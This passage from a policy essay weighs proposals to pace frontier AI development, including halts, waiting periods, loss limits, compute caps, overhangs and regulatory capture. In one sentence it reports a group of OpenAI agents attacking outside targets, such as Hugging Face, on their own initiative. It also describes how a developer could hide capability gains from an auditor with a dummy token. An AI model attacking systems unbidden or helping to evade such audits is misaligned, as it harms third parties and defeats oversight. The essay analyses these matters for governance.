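Private money could easily make up for lost public grants, but it would be much less likely to keep research going under a legal ban. Investors pay for research because they expect to sell the results. If selling them became illegal, a company couldn't justify the expense, and during a long ban capital and talented people would move to other industries.

Relocation is a more serious objection. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 for fear of losing ground to China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, made the same case.

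Research may not move to other countries easily. Most industries depend on a few clusters of skilled people, investors and suppliers, which are hard to rebuild elsewhere. When American regulators made new nuclear plants uneconomical, reactor research seems to have slowed worldwide. Countries that openly flout international rules also tend not to attract the best researchers. Governments can prosecute people where they live as well as where they work. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

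AI is harder to regulate because researchers can work remotely and send a finished model anywhere as a file. More importantly, research can continue abroad without anyone moving, since Chinese developers already have capable teams a few months behind the American ones.

Amodei concedes that this restricts what democracies can do alone. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Suppose the lead is seven months and American companies cut their pace by half while Chinese companies keep theirs. The lead then lasts 14 months, during which the Americans make seven months of progress, so they delay the frontier by seven months. A gentler slowdown would produce the same delay over a longer time.

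The measured lead is about four to eight months, while Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A slowdown by democracies alone would therefore fall well short of that unless the lead grew. Amodei wants to keep American export controls on chips, which could lengthen the lead. Followers also learn from the leaders' models, so they would probably slow down somewhat too, and democracies may be able to slow down for longer than the lead suggests.

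### Ideas and chips that pile up

Even if everyone obeys a halt, the unused ideas and chips that build up could undo much of its effect once it ends. Larsen and colleagues add that a rival could steal the unused ideas while the halt is still in force.

The effect of a halt would depend heavily on its terms. Suppose, for example, that developers train no better model for a year. In a normal year, training compute grows fourfold and methods improve threefold.

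| What else stops during that year | Unused gain at the end | Lasting delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12-fold | None |
| Research on methods | 4-fold | 5 months |
| Growth in compute | 3-fold | 7 months |
| Both | None | 12 months |

In the top row, the delay disappears as soon as the companies finish their next large training run, which might take three or four months. The example probably overstates the overhang, because researchers learn things from training frontier models that they can't learn from small experiments, and they would have no better models to help them with the work. On the other hand, the five months in the second row may be too long, because research would partly catch up.

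The unused gain also matters for safety, because developers and regulators would face one model trained with 12 times the effective compute of its predecessor instead of a year of gradual improvement. Larsen and colleagues still favour such limits. They argue that a slowdown that creates an overhang is harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time does good. Governments might also keep the limits in place or lift them gradually, which would prevent the jump.

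Larsen and colleagues add that almost every plan for slowing AI creates some overhang. Companies that move chips from research to serving customers can move them back, and companies that hold back a finished model for some months have a better one ready when the wait ends. To reduce this overhang, Larsen and colleagues would limit progress in pretraining methods as well as the training of frontier models, which brings their preferred plan closer to a full research halt.

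### What the companies propose

The companies' own plans are much milder than a ban. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement now signed by 1,386 people, including Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories want the option of slowing down, but the statement doesn't ask anyone to do so yet. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, signed but warned that it would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

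On 12 September, Amodei went further and said that developers should slow down, though without halting training or technical progress. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, that nobody had told them to attack. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
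2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Berkowitz reports that the heads of the other leading companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. None of them committed to a particular speed.

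At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on AI systems that improve AI. Reuters, as cited by Parekh, reports that he proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can be used to help build its successor. Anthropic has itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

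The length of the wait makes a large difference. Suppose a company finishes four new models a year. Its researchers would have to rely on the previous model for 56 days a year with a 14-day wait, and for 360 days with a 90-day wait. The longer wait would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build a better one, but human research would continue, with help from the older model. The six-week delay in pretraining is a small version of the overhang example, because Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods in the meantime.

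### Limits on loss

Between Amodei's two essays, Pachocki proposed common limits on pretraining loss. Developers would promise not to cross an agreed limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code. The company's best unreleased model in November was at 0.732. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the pace of the previous nine months, or in almost a year and a half at its older pace.

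One number can't apply to every company without adjustment. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. On Anthropic's measure, even Claude 1 from 2023 was far below Pachocki's range. OpenAI employees answered that the correction would be easy and that the company hadn't yet made a specific proposal.

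Cheating is harder to deal with. A developer could add a meaningless token to the model's vocabulary and give it a probability of 10% at every step. Every real token would then have nine tenths of its former probability, which would raise the loss by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. That would hide almost three quarters of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and users would not notice if the developer filtered the token out. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. They think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

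Kaplan, in his reply for Anthropic, likes loss as a research tool but sees the same weakness. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he also objects that a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. He also worries that companies held at the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could spend the time finding better ways to train models. Better pretraining methods could therefore accumulate while the limit was in place.

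凤凰网 reports that, besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would close the largest gap but make the approach more complicated, because the companies would have to agree on several measurements and could cheat on each in different ways.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit how much compute companies use to improve capabilities. In their example, a company cuts this from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses much of the rest to serve customers. It logs what its chips are doing and publishes a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could keep the error in the breakdown to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

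This compute cap covers experiments, so it would slow both training and research. However, limiting capability research to a fixed share of compute doesn't hold back a growing company for long. If total compute grows fourfold a year, a company that cuts the share from 66% to 20% will be using as much compute for capability research as it did before the cut within about ten months. To keep the amount constant, it would have to keep lowering the share.

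| Proposal | What it restricts | Nearest kind of halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban | Research on better methods, and publishing it | Publication halt and full research halt |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Use of large clusters and some research on methods | Loose compute cap and partial research halt |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | None |
| Amodei's waiting period | How soon a new model may help build the next | Partial research halt |
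| Pachocki's common limits | The pretraining loss of new models | None |
| Dean and Larsen's reallocation | Compute for improving capabilities | Compute cap |

None of these proposals would cut public grants, and only Yudkowsky and Soares would stop publication. The companies and their advisers focus on work inside the companies, where most frontier research now happens.

### What would happen to safety research

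A halt could also stop work that makes AI safer, because the same research often improves both safety and capability. Training models on human feedback began largely as safety research. OpenAI then used it to make InstructGPT far better at following instructions. A strict ban on better methods would have made that work hard to permit.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capability work in a way that is practical for limits on compute. They exempt narrow safety research, as well as access for outsiders, since outside users spread knowledge of what the models can do, although the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capability work. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict harmless work than allow capability work. They also largely ignore work that uses little compute, so theoretical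 safety research could continue, but the limits would restrict large safety experiments that might also make models more capable.

A publication halt would be harder on outsiders. Even if it allowed papers purely about safety, it would end the release of model weights, which university researchers use to study what happens inside a model. It would also slow the spread of safety methods that also improve performance. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic relies on other companies adopting published safety techniques.

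Restricting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, as Kokotajlo's side argued in the dispute over Plan A. The critic answered that people who still aren't worried have already ignored plenty of evidence, so more would hardly change their minds. But some influential people did change their minds in 2026. In 2023, Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. One of the two things that changed his view was the Hugging Face incident, which outside investigators had examined in public.

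Extra time helps safety only if researchers can use it and can recognise success. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman, who prefers compute caps, warns that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Without such evidence, companies might end a slowdown because they have lost patience or a rival has caught up.

### Whether the companies are serving themselves

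Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that if they didn't, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect them from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks why the industry should regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown.

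EconoTimes describes several ways the leading AI companies could benefit from a slowdown. Slowing down voluntarily might prevent stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Expensive safety standards and tighter limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. The companies could also earn back what they have spent, and cite safety as the reason if their models stopped improving.

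METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before counts against the last suspicion. The concern about competitors is harder to dismiss, because a company with billions in revenue can easily pay for auditors and embedded evaluators, while a small one may struggle. Anthropic has since partly met Sacks's challenge, but its 14-day wait is far shorter than the one it wants the law to impose. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect the plan to cost much.

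A slowdown could still work if companies supported it for selfish reasons, but those reasons affect which kind they are likely to accept. Companies would benefit most from rules that hold back competitors that are behind them and leave existing products on sale. Strict limits on their own experiments would hurt them most.
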